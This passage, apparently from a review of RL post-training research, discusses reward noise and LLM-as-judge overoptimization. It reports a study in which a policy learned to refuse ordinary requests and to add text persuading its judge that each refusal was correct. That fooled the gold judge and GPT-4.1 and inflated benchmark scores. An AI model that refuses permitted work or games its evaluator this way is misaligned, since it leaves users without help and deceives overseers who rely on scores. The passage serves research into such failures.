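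Zhu and Kang were also stricter about what counts as wrong. They found that 16.4% of the answers labeled wrong in an existing dataset were correct, because the answer key was incomplete or the checking software didn't recognize an equivalent form. They removed these using GPT-5 Pro, a second model check and manual inspection of samples. If the other study's wrong answers contained the same share of correct ones, its 70% noise rate would actually be 59%.

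Gupta and Joshi try to reconcile Zhu and Kang's result with more optimistic ones by distinguishing randomly reversed labels from wrong answers that match the model's own mistakes. The distinction is sound, but it can't explain why the results differ, because both studies used the model's own mistakes.

Both studies tested frozen errors, not random ones. Whenever an affected problem came up, the checker rejected the right answer and accepted the same wrong one, which rewarded a mistake the model already tended to make. In Zhu and Kang's experiment, the policy earned about two and a half times as much reward on wrong answers as on correct ones, and its responses became shorter and less varied. A method for correcting noisy rewards didn't help, even when given the true noise rate, because it assumes that errors don't depend on the question.

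Human errors did similar damage. Zhu and Kang corrected 372 of 600 training examples from a dataset for translating questions into database queries. Training on the corrected examples instead of the originals raised accuracy by 5.7 to 12.1 points across five larger models.

### Policies that learn to fool the judge

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, studied the effect of having a judge score open-ended responses throughout training. A large open model, gpt-oss-120b, acted as the gold judge and rated responses from 0 to 9. The researchers trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its ratings, either directly or after writing out their reasoning. They then used each of these judges to train policies for up to 1,200 steps and had the gold judge score the policies' responses.

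Policies trained with judges that didn't reason showed the usual pattern of overoptimization. They earned nearly the highest possible score from their own judge, while their score from the gold judge rose and then fell. With larger judges, the gold judge's score peaked higher and fell later, but neither the largest judge, with 14 billion parameters, nor a KL penalty prevented the fall.

When the judge had learned from the gold judge's written reasoning, the gold score kept rising along with the judge's own score. The increase was slow for 700 to 1,000 steps and then steep. But when the researchers read more than 100 responses from one of these policies, they found that every one refused an ordinary request and added text that persuaded the judge the refusal was correct.

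The gold judge failed to detect the trick, even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn about it. GPT-4.1 also failed to detect it. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, this 8-billion-parameter policy scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part of the Arena-Hard benchmark, above several much stronger models.

The judges' agreement with the gold judge on ordinary responses did not predict the problem. In the table, 100 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

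| Judge used in training | Agreement with the gold judge | Gold score late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| The same, with written criteria for each prompt | 89.7 | Low |
| 8 billion parameters, reasoning learned without the gold judge's examples | 86.0 | Low |
| 8 billion parameters, reasoning learned from the gold judge | 89.3 | High, at least partly through deception |

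The gold judge still gave low scores to policies trained with the judge that had the highest agreement. Random label flips can't be the main cause, because the gold judge always gave its most probable rating when it labeled the training data. The reasoning judges sampled a new chain of reasoning for every response, so their scores could vary between calls, but this variation didn't stop the policy from finding a strategy that worked often enough to be reinforced.

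The deception also shows a weakness in experiments that treat a model's score as the truth. The policies trained with reasoning judges scored highest in the study, yet one of the top scorers was refusing to do what users asked, which was clear only from reading its responses.
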